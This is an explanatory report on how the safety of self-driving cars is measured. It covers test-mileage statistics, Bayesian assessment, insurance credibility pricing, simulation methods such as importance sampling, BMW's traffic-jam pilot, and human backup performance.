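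$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda m)^k e^{-\lambda m}}{k!}$$

For $k = 0$ this is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, an analyst sets that chance to 5% and solves for the rate:

$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

If a fleet drives $m$ miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on its event rate is about $3/m$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A fleet with a higher rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of such a clean record. The probability that the true rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the car before the test.

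About 1.26 people died per 100 million miles on US roads in 2023. To bring the bound down to that rate, a fleet must drive $3 / (1.26 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 240 million miles, without a death. If people die during the test, the bound is the rate at which that many deaths or fewer would have a 5% chance. For one death, $e^{-\lambda m}(1 + \lambda m) = 0.05$, which gives $\lambda m = 4.74$.

| Deaths during the test | Value of $\lambda m$ | Miles needed |
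|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 240 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 380 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 500 million |

(Several people can die in one crash, so the model really fits fatal crashes better than deaths. The difference is small enough to ignore here.)

A test that allows no deaths also often fails cars that are safer than human drivers. Over 240 million miles, a car as safe as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time, one with half the human death rate about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it about 74%. So 240 million miles is a minimum, and a company should expect to need more unless its car is much safer than human drivers.

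Small counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, discusses a report that put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. One crash made up a third of the evidence, which implies about three crashes in total. With three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, even if the drivers' rate is known exactly.

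### Three questions about test mileage

In 2016, Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to demonstrate their reliability. People cite the study for both "hundreds of millions of miles" and "billions of miles" because it gives separate estimates for three questions.

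| Question, at 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (human rate 77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| How many miles without an event show that the rate is no higher than the human one? | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| How many miles measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| How many miles show that a car 20% better than humans really is better? | 11 billion | 161 million |

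The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to the US traffic death rate in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 8.8 billion figure is the number of miles a fleet would have to drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, if that rate matched the human one. The random error in a count of $x$ events is about $\sqrt{x}$, so the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{x}$. The 95% margin, $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, falls to 0.2 at 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A safer car would need even more miles to reach 96 deaths.

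The 11 billion figure is also based on requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. With 5 billion miles, the power is only 50%. If the car is 5% better than human drivers rather than 20%, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles.

These totals are in the billions because the assumed improvement is small. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect, but still a lot to drive before release. With the same confidence and power, an exact Poisson version of the test requires about 1.8 billion miles for a car with half the human death rate and about 580 million for a car with a fifth of the human rate.

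Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as a fixed, known number, although they noted that it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate would raise the requirement further. They concluded that companies cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, and recommended pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

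Their conclusion holds up better for deaths than for injuries. On its *Safety Impact* page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than any of the mileages the table gives for injuries. But Waymo drove those miles after releasing its cars to the public, so they do not help a regulator who wants proof that a new company's car is safe before its release.

### Koopman's twenty years

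In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated how long Waymo would take to meet the zero-death requirement. When he wrote, Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. At 5 miles a ride, that is 13 million miles a year, so 300 million miles would take 23 years. At 7 miles a ride, it would take 16.5 years. He rounded the estimate to 20 years without a death, and called Waymo's statements that it was already saving lives "hype".

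The mileage in that estimate is now badly out of date. The trade association NetChoice says Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times the earlier figure, and by March 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 300 million miles takes less than a year and a half. Waymo's total has passed the 240 million miles in the first row of the table of deaths, although that row applies only if no death counts against the company.

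Koopman's other reservation, which applies whatever the mileage, is about software updates. He reached his figure of 20 years by assuming that no update would ever introduce a new defect, which he described as wildly favourable to Waymo. In a later reply to a reader, he still expected it to be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale, and added that Waymo's results would not carry over to other companies in any case. Until then, he expects people to judge robotaxis incident by incident. He says society will demand this, without claiming that it is the best method on utilitarian grounds.

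### Rare conditions inside a large total

A condition that makes up one mile in every thousand accounts for only 270,000 of 270 million miles. If the fleet has had no injury crashes in that condition, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its injury crash rate of 3 per 270,000 miles, or about 11 per million. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 per million miles, averaged over all conditions on the kinds of road it compares. The cars could therefore still be about three times as dangerous in that condition as human drivers are on average.

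| Share of miles | Miles driven in the condition | Upper bound with no injury crash, per million miles | Compared with the human benchmark | Total fleet miles needed to match the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 million | 1.1 | 0.3 times | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 270,000 | 11 | 3 times | 800 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27,000 | 111 | 29 times | 8 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,700 | 1,111 | 295 times | 80 billion |

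Human drivers probably also do worse than usual in many of these conditions. A fair comparison needs a human benchmark for the same condition, which may not exist because police reports seldom record how many miles people drive past road works or through standing water.

The problem will not show up in the overall crash rate either. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 180 in total. If one mile in a thousand were driven in a condition where the rate was 11 per million miles, those miles would add about three crashes. That is too few to notice, because a count of 180 varies by about 13 in either direction through chance alone.

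For something a car encounters briefly, such as a stopped school bus, it is more natural to count encounters than miles. After $n$ encounters without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ per encounter, so 300 such encounters are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. A fleet that passes thousands of school buses a week would detect a failure rate of 1% very quickly. Floods are much harder to assess this way because a company may go months without encountering one. Engineers also have to be able to find the encounters in the logs, so they can't use this method for conditions that nobody has listed.

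### When the miles are not alike

All of these calculations assume that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent. Software updates are the most common way these assumptions fail. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, and each new version needs some road testing of its own. Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every six weeks. Each version gets 24 million miles, and even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is 12.5 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Injury rates are much easier to assess. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over the same distance, so a version as bad as human drivers would stand out within weeks.

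Restarting the count of test miles from zero after every update is too strict, since most updates leave most of the system unchanged. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe one case where the old miles would still count. If a simple, separate safety system catches most of the main software's errors, and engineers leave the safety system unchanged, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant as the main software changes. The researchers do not accept a falling rate of takeovers by human test drivers as a substitute for this kind of argument, because that trend does not measure safety.

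Moving to a new city also changes the crash rate. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The cars' record relative to human drivers varies too. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but 4% above it in Austin, where there was little data.

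Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June. Through that month, the company's cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a crash that caused a serious injury or worse, which it reports as a 100% reduction compared with human drivers. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had none about 15% of the time.

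The problem is harder when failures have many causes, each very rare. Engineers call this a heavy tail. Suppose two companies each have a car that meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first car's surprises come from 10 causes, each turning up once every 10 million miles. The second car's come from 1,000 causes, each turning up once every billion miles. Both companies permanently fix every cause as soon as they see it. After 270 million miles, the first company has almost certainly found all 10. The second has found and fixed about 237, but its car still meets 0.76 surprises per million miles. Early test data could look the same for both cars. The companies can tell which kind of car they have only later, by checking whether the problems they find are repeats or new.

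Severity can also have a heavy tail. The Poisson calculation counts a crash that kills one person and a failure that kills fifty as one event each, and the clean record beforehand would look the same in either case.

The assumption of independent miles also fails for the shared failures that Koopman and Widen describe. Doubling the number of cars in a city doubles the miles driven, but not the number of winters or city-wide power cuts the fleet has been through. If a fleet has gone two years without a city-wide failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 such failures a year, whether the fleet has 100 cars or 10,000.

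A failure that affects many cars at once can carry a large expected harm even if it is unlikely. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and has a 1% chance each year of a failure that kills 100 people. The average is one death a year, or 0.5 per 100 million miles, which is 40% of the human death rate. The fleet also has a 97% chance of going three years without such a failure, so driving more test miles barely helps to detect the risk. Engineers have to look for the shared cause directly, and a company can limit the possible damage by staggering updates across the fleet.

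### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation uses only miles and crashes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, one of Zhao's co-authors objected that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. Those precautions are evidence too, and a Bayesian analysis can include them in its prior, the probability it gives each possible failure rate before testing. The analysis then updates the prior with the test results.

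Choosing the prior is difficult. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and one chosen for mathematical convenience can make the result more optimistic than anyone intended. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to specify much less. In their example, the assessor states only a confidence, $\theta$, that the car has met its engineering goal of a death rate of $\epsilon$ or lower, and a lower bound on the death rate that any real vehicle could achieve. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

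If nobody has died, the worst case has a simple form. It puts all of the confidence $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$, since any better car would explain the clean record more easily. The remaining $1 - \theta$ goes just above the acceptable rate $p$, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability that the true rate is at or below $p$ is at least

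$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human death rate that RAND used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and $\epsilon$ at one hundredth of that. They require 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence before road testing that the goal has been met | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
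| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The first and last rows come from Zhao and colleagues, and the middle one follows from the formula. An assessor who is undecided beforehand needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. Someone who is already 95% confident needs no road testing, so much of the argument is about where that confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the verification of simple safety systems, failure-free simulation, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. A new kind of learned system has almost no such record, so prior confidence of 90% is difficult to defend.

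At the same target and with 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the mileage required by the paper's formula from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. Most of the increase comes from the assumed floor of one death per $10^{15}$ miles. Once somebody has died, the least favourable prior puts the 90% on a car at that floor. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts very strongly as evidence for the dangerous car. With a floor of one death per $10^{12}$ miles, the requirement falls to about 920 million miles. Nobody can measure either floor, so an assessor should report how much the required mileage depends on it.

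Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to a new city or software version. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, and the assessor has some confidence that city B is no more dangerous for it. If the assessor is certain of this, the car needs no more testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles without a death in city B. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in city A, because the assessor was already 90% confident that the car met its goal in A before it drove there, but has only a weaker, indirect belief about B.

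Driving more miles in city A eventually weakens the case for safety in city B. A very long clean record in A suggests that A may have been unusually easy, in which case the assessor can learn little about B from it. It is reasonable to have the same worry about a company that tests for years in a sunny suburb and then moves somewhere with snow.

Conclusions about rare failures also depend on how detailed the failure records are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows the driving software's plan or intervenes. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and twice misses a real danger. A coarser log would show only four errors, without separating the two kinds. They find that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic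 conclusions even when an assessor tries to use it conservatively. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which the most pessimistic prior for one question can be optimistic for another.

The errors are hard to sort correctly. When the monitor brakes and no crash follows, an engineer has to work out, usually in simulation, what would have happened without the braking.

### Carrying crash data to a new city

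Insurers have to set a price in a new city before the fleet has driven there. Their traditional method, called credibility theory, blends a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{own rate} + (1 - Z) \times \text{average rate}, \qquad Z = \frac{w}{w + K}$$

Here $w$ is the city's exposure in miles, and $K$ is the typical random variation within a city divided by the variation between cities. A city's own record gets less weight when $K$ is large, as it is when rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter, and more weight when cities really differ from one another, which makes $K$ small.

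The preprint *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies this to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The crashes include minor ones and ones that were someone else's fault, so the crash rates are much higher than the injury rates above.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Weight $Z$ | Blended rate |
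|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply that $K$ is about 56 million miles, so a city needs that much driving before its own record counts for half of the estimate. None of the four cities had reached that mileage. The figure covers crashes of every kind, which are far more common than deaths.

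Blending makes sense for an insurer, who wants estimates that are accurate on average across many cities, but it is less suitable for a safety regulator. Austin's own rate of 10.15 is the highest of the four, but the blended estimate of 6.12 makes it look ordinary. Blending would also lower the estimate for a city where the car has a real problem, until the car had driven many more miles there.

Jang estimated each city's mileage by dividing the miles according to the city's share of Waymo's total driving up to December 2025, which gives Austin 6.3% and Phoenix 40.2%. Comparing those shares with Waymo's city totals for June 2026 suggests that in the first half of 2026 Austin had about 11% of the four cities' miles and Phoenix about a quarter. The preprint therefore probably overstates Austin's crash rate and understates Phoenix's, and some of the apparent difference between the cities probably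 comes from these mileage estimates.

To predict rates in cities with no data, Jang adds a measure of how similar cities are, which a neural network learns from road layouts, population data and crash records for human drivers. The prediction for Boston then relies mostly on data from San Francisco, and the prediction for Denver mostly on data from Austin and Phoenix. The central predictions are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all far below 2.90, the lowest rate among the four observed cities.

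A likely reason is that the published formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version in about 99% of the crash records raises the rate roughly sixfold. Including this effect would put the three cities between about 4 and 7, in line with the others. An insurer who used the published medians would charge far too little.

The ranges are wide. Miami's runs from 0.045 to 11.3, a factor of about 250. When Jang left out each city in turn and predicted it from the other three, partial pooling did far better than assuming a single rate for all cities, but using the learned similarities between cities did no better than treating them as interchangeable. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to show any advantage over a simpler measure of similarity.

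Jang also acknowledges that a measure learned from road features and human crashes may miss risks specific to machines, such as those from construction zones and emergency vehicles. Two cities can be equally dangerous for human drivers even if one has far more of the road works that the software fails to recognise.

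## Tests and simulation before release

Crash rates become informative only after a fleet has driven many miles among the public. Before that, developers have to look for dangerous conditions on test tracks, in simulation and on public roads with a trained driver ready to intervene. They also have to judge how much danger they have missed.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

A car can be dangerous even when none of its parts has failed. For example, a camera could work as designed and still not pick out a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. ISO 26262 deals with failures, so carmakers use a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that come from the limits of a working system. Engineers call this subject the "safety of the intended functionality". Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the standard sorts the scenarios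 in a system's operational design domain into four areas.

| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | The car follows another car on a dry road |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Low sun blinds the camera, and engineers have a recording of it |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The car mistakes a mirrored shopfront for open road, and nobody has noticed |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A carnival float blocks the street, and the car would stop for it |

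Engineers deal with known hazards by changing the system, for example by adding a sensor or narrowing the operating domain. They have to find unknown hazards before they can fix them. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the procedure, in which a team lists the hazardous things the car might do, sets a limit for the residual risk, and searches for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. The team tests the known scenarios and then looks for unknown ones, for which the standard recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. After release, the team has to monitor whether its estimate of the residual risk was accurate.

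The standard includes a worked example about automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking unnecessarily. In the example, false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions among human drivers. If humans had one such collision every 2 million km, the rule of three would require 6 million km of test driving without false braking. Driving that far is expensive but possible, unlike driving the distance needed for fatal crashes. Yet Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft standard under which about as much road testing is appropriate for Level 3 systems as for Level 2. With so little road driving, most of the evidence for a Level 3 system has to come from test tracks and simulation.

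Nobody can measure the risk left in the unknown hazardous area, because a team cannot test a scenario it has not thought of. A partial substitute is a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If a test fleet records 5,000 unusual events, and 50 of them are each the only one of their kind, then about 1% (50 in 5,000) of the next unusual events will be of a kind the team has never seen. This estimate applies only to the roads and seasons of the test, and to events that somebody recognised as unusual. It also does not measure how harmful the new kinds will be.

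### Scenario-based assessment

Scenario-based assessment uses data collected before release to estimate frequency, chance of harm and severity, the three terms of the risk formula in the first section. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) describes the steps used at TNO, a Dutch research organisation.

Researchers first record ordinary traffic with instrumented cars and sort the recordings into categories. One category is the cut-in, in which another vehicle changes lane in front of the recording car. A few numbers describe each cut-in, including the speeds of both vehicles, the gap between them and how quickly the other vehicle moves sideways.

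The recordings also show how often each scenario occurs. TNO found 6,316 cut-ins in just over 110,000 km of European highway driving, or about one every 17 km. Researchers need to know which values occur together, too. Drivers who left a smaller gap tended to move across more slowly, so a simulator that chose the gap and the sideways speed independently would produce too many abrupt cut-ins with small gaps.

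The driving software then goes through many variations of each scenario in simulation. Op den Camp and colleagues warn against simulating only the scenes that look critical, because how critical a scene is can depend on the system being tested. An ordinary cut-in, for example, can become an emergency if the software detects the other vehicle late.

The researchers estimate the likely injuries in each simulated crash and then add up the risk. Suppose the software crashes in one of every 10 million cut-ins, and one such crash in 20 causes a serious injury. A billion kilometres of driving would include about 57 million cut-ins, 5.7 crashes and 0.29 serious injuries. The researchers repeat this for every category in the operating domain. Where categories overlap, the total counts some of the risk twice, so it is an upper bound.

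Driving data contain few examples of the situations most likely to cause crashes. The German part of TNO's data has 161 cut-ins, enough to estimate their overall frequency to within about 15%. But if the dangerous cut-ins are the most extreme 1 in 1,000, the German data probably contain none, and the full set contains only about six. Researchers then have to extend a fitted curve into a range where they have almost no observations.

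Pooling data helps with this. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe European projects that link different organisations' scenario databases. They call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite". The projects are still developing ways to measure how much of an operating domain the linked databases cover.

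### Importance sampling

Even a good scenario model produces very few crashes if the simulated traffic behaves normally. Importance sampling is a way to simulate dangerous events more often than they occur in real traffic and then correct the results for the difference.

Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one encounter out of 10,000. The automated car crashes in 1% of those encounters and in none of the others, so its crash probability is one in a million per encounter. An engineer who doesn't know that hard braking leads to the crashes, and simulates a million encounters at random, has a 37% chance of seeing no crash.

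Now the engineer makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the simulations. Out of 10,000 simulations, 5,000 include hard braking and about 50 end in a crash. Hard braking is 5,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. In general, if $P(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ on the road and $Q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, the estimate from $n$ simulations is

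$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k \, \frac{P(x_k)}{Q(x_k)}$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if simulation $k$ ends in a crash and 0 if it does not.

| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with hard braking | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Simulations needed for about 50 crashes | 50 million | 10,000 |
| Estimated crash probability | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

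The correction requires $P$, the frequency on real roads, which the simulation cannot provide. If drivers actually brake that hard once in 2,000 encounters, the true crash probability is five times the estimate, no matter how many simulations the engineer runs.

The method can also miss dangers in the scenes it makes less common. Suppose the car also crashes once in every million gentle encounters, perhaps because of a reflection. The true risk is then two in a million. The 10,000 simulations include only 5,000 gentle encounters, so they will almost certainly contain no such crash, and the estimate will be about half the true value. If one does occur, its weight is about 2 and the estimate jumps to about a hundred times the true value. The method therefore works well only if an engineer already knows roughly where the danger is.

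### The curse of rarity and accelerated testing

The example changed only one car's braking. In busy traffic, several road users make new decisions every moment, and a simulation's weight is the product of the ratios for all these decisions. If a simulation makes 20 decisions twice as likely as they are on the road, its weight is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Other simulations have much larger weights, and a few of them can dominate the result. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with a few road users.

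A neural network might learn which decisions to change, but it would have to learn from events that hardly ever happen. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity: the events of interest are so rare that most of the available data contain little information about them. In each training step, the computer averages over many examples to decide how to adjust the network. If only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples are safety-critical, the rest add noise to that average without helping to improve safety. Under a simplifying assumption, Liu and Feng prove that

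$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \geq \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}}{\rho}$$

where the two variances are those of the average computed from all the examples and from the critical ones alone. If one example in a million is critical, leaving out the others reduces the variance at least a millionfold.

Deciding which examples are critical is harder. The network needs near misses as well as crashes to learn which actions prevent a crash. Even in a recording of a crash, the minutes before anybody did anything dangerous may be useless.

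In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used this idea to test automated cars. They trained the other vehicles in a simulation to behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at selected moments. In one preliminary experiment, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps as uncritical. A network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

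Their basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. In normal simulated traffic, the automated car crashed in 0.0000158% of drives, and the researchers needed 190 million drives to estimate that rate to within 30%. Among the trained vehicles, it crashed in 0.321% of drives, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the estimate from drives among the trained vehicles matched the first within the precision of the test and needed only about 91,000 drives. At a simulated German roundabout, the number of drives needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760.

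These speed-ups are impressive, but both the fast and slow tests are simulations. The fast test gives the same answer as a slow test that uses the same model of human driving. Feng and colleagues based that model on recordings of real traffic and take it to represent the real world. They also found that a different training method, in which the network learned from traffic it controlled itself, led to crash rates that were too low. They could detect this error because they had also run the slow test, which a company short of time might skip.

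Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles. This tested real steering and braking, but the car's cameras had no physical vehicles to detect. Across the simulated and physical tests, they report that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in normal traffic.

### BMW's traffic-jam system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 is a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method BMW used to develop the system and get it approved. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative and do not describe the actual car.

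The engineers first set a limit on the risk. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours of comparable driving, or $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. BMW aims for a positive risk balance, meaning less risk than with human drivers, plus a safety margin. The engineers then list hazardous scenarios and give each one a share of the permitted risk.

Some scenarios are rare enough to accept without any countermeasure. In the example, there has been one report in ten years of a tree falling onto a German motorway. To be cautious, the engineers assume one every five years, then calculate how often a tree would land just ahead of a car using the system. Even if the car never reacted, this would cause $6 \times 10^{-10}$ severe injuries per hour, 0.4% of the rate for human drivers. In other cases, the engineers remove a function. For example, if the sensors could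 not make automatic lane changes safe enough, the car would stay in its lane.

The main example is a partly blocked lane. The car ahead swerves around a vehicle stopped between two lanes, and the automated car suddenly has that vehicle in front of it. Fleet data suggest this happens once every 50 hours. If the car did not react, it would always crash, and one crash in ten would be fatal. To stay within the risk allotted to this scenario, the car may fail to react in at most one encounter in 2 million. Proving that directly would take about 2 million successful trials.

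The engineers therefore divide the system into parts and test them separately. A camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) each look for obstacles, and the car brakes if at least two of them call for it. Suppose the engineers stage the scenario 1,000 times on a test track, and the sensors miss the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. Since no misses in 1,000 trials does not mean that a sensor never fails, they estimate each failure probability as the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two:

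$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1002}, \quad p_2 = \frac{2}{1002}, \quad p_3 = \frac{3}{1002}$$

If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the vehicle is

$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about one in 91,000. Testing the three sensors as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful trials to support the same estimate. The result is still 22 times the permitted failure rate, but the engineers have reached it with 1,000 trials.

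The calculation is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter out of 10,000, something such as thick spray blinds two sensors at once. The car would then fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, and there would be a 90% chance that 1,000 trials include no such encounter.

To address this problem, Werling and colleagues use sensors that work on different physical principles and train the software for each on separate data. They also model the shared causes they know about. For example, radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background, and rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. They put such relationships into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, with a probability distribution for each variable.

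Engineers use track experiments to decide which variables to include, but a poorly designed experiment can miss one that matters. In an artificial example, the angle of the stopped vehicle has no effect on a sensor when the automated car is moving slowly, but a large effect when it is moving fast. Engineers who started at low speed and changed one factor at a time would conclude from 100 trials that the angle did not matter. They would find the effect with 96 trials that covered every combination of high and low values.

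To calculate the risk, a computer draws 100,000 versions of the blocked-lane scenario from the network. For each one, it calculates when the sensors detect the vehicle, when the car brakes, whether and how fast it hits the vehicle, and how likely a severe injury is. The first result was $1.12 \times 10^{-6}$ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the human rate for all scenarios together.

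The engineers then found that the car's own speed contributed most to the risk, and that more accurate braking would have made little difference. A lower top speed would have made the system unavailable too often. But the fleet data showed that vehicles usually stopped between lanes because the next lane was congested, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could travel than the traffic beside it. This may be the most useful kind of result from a simulation, because the engineers could find the cause and choose a remedy even if the estimated injury rate was inaccurate.

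The final estimate leaves out several kinds of risk. Werling and colleagues don't simulate software bugs because they know of no accepted way to assign them a probability. They rely instead on the development rules in ISO 26262, which in their experience make bugs rare enough. In the blocked-lane example, they also ignore errors in locating the lane and measuring the car's own speed. They exclude crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. A car could therefore meet the limit without satisfying Koopman and Widen, who want it to do better than human drivers when all its crashes are counted.

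### What simulation leaves out

The calculated risk covers only the scenarios in the catalogue, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no method they know of can guarantee a complete list of hazards, even for a system that only follows other cars through traffic jams on dry motorways. The list would be far longer for a taxi that works in whole cities in all weather. Betschinske and colleagues compared ways of reducing the amount of road testing, found substantial shortcomings in all of them, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Their conclusion is more credible because a car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests funded the work.

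Simulated road users may also behave differently from real ones. Liu and Feng point out that dangerous behaviour can have a probability of around one in a million, so even a tiny absolute error in a model of human driving can have serious consequences. A model that puts the probability at one in a million when it is really two in a million is almost perfect by most measures, but it underestimates the risk by half. People may also change their behaviour once automated cars are common. If drivers learn that these cars always give way, they may cut in front of them more often than recordings made before release suggest.

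A simulated result's margin of error does not cover mistakes of this kind. The margin in BMW's example, about 19%, reflects only the random variation between sets of 100,000 draws. If the blocked lane turned up every 25 hours instead of the assumed 50, the true risk would be double the estimate, far outside the margin.

Engineers can check parts of a simulation against reality. Werling and colleagues recommend running some scenes with both the simplified model and the actual vehicle, and Op den Camp and de Gelder want a manufacturer to document how it validated every model it used. The best check would be to publish a predicted injury rate before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. None of these studies does so. Werling and colleagues say that the Personal Pilot is performing within expected norms on the road, but they give no figures, and their lead author works for BMW.

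Such a comparison would take 20 years for severe injuries if 10,000 cars each used the system for 100 hours a year. At the human rate in BMW's example, the rule of three requires 20 million hours without a severe injury. The assumptions behind the prediction are much quicker to check. The same fleet would meet about 20,000 partly blocked lanes in its first year, enough to show whether such lanes are as common as the engineers assumed and how often two sensors miss the same vehicle.

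## Experiments on people who rely on automation

Level 2 and Level 3 cars depend on a human when the machine reaches its limit, so testing only the machine leaves out part of the safety system. Psychologists began studying how people back up automated systems long before self-driving cars existed. Their experiments suggest that people perform worst as backups in rare, unforeseen situations, when a backup is most needed.

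### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft, that automation makes operators worse at watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators are left with both jobs, along with the tasks engineers don't know how to automate.

Manual skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also has to work out what is happening. A driver who takes over from a car has a few seconds to do this, whereas Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

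Even highly motivated people cannot watch a system effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

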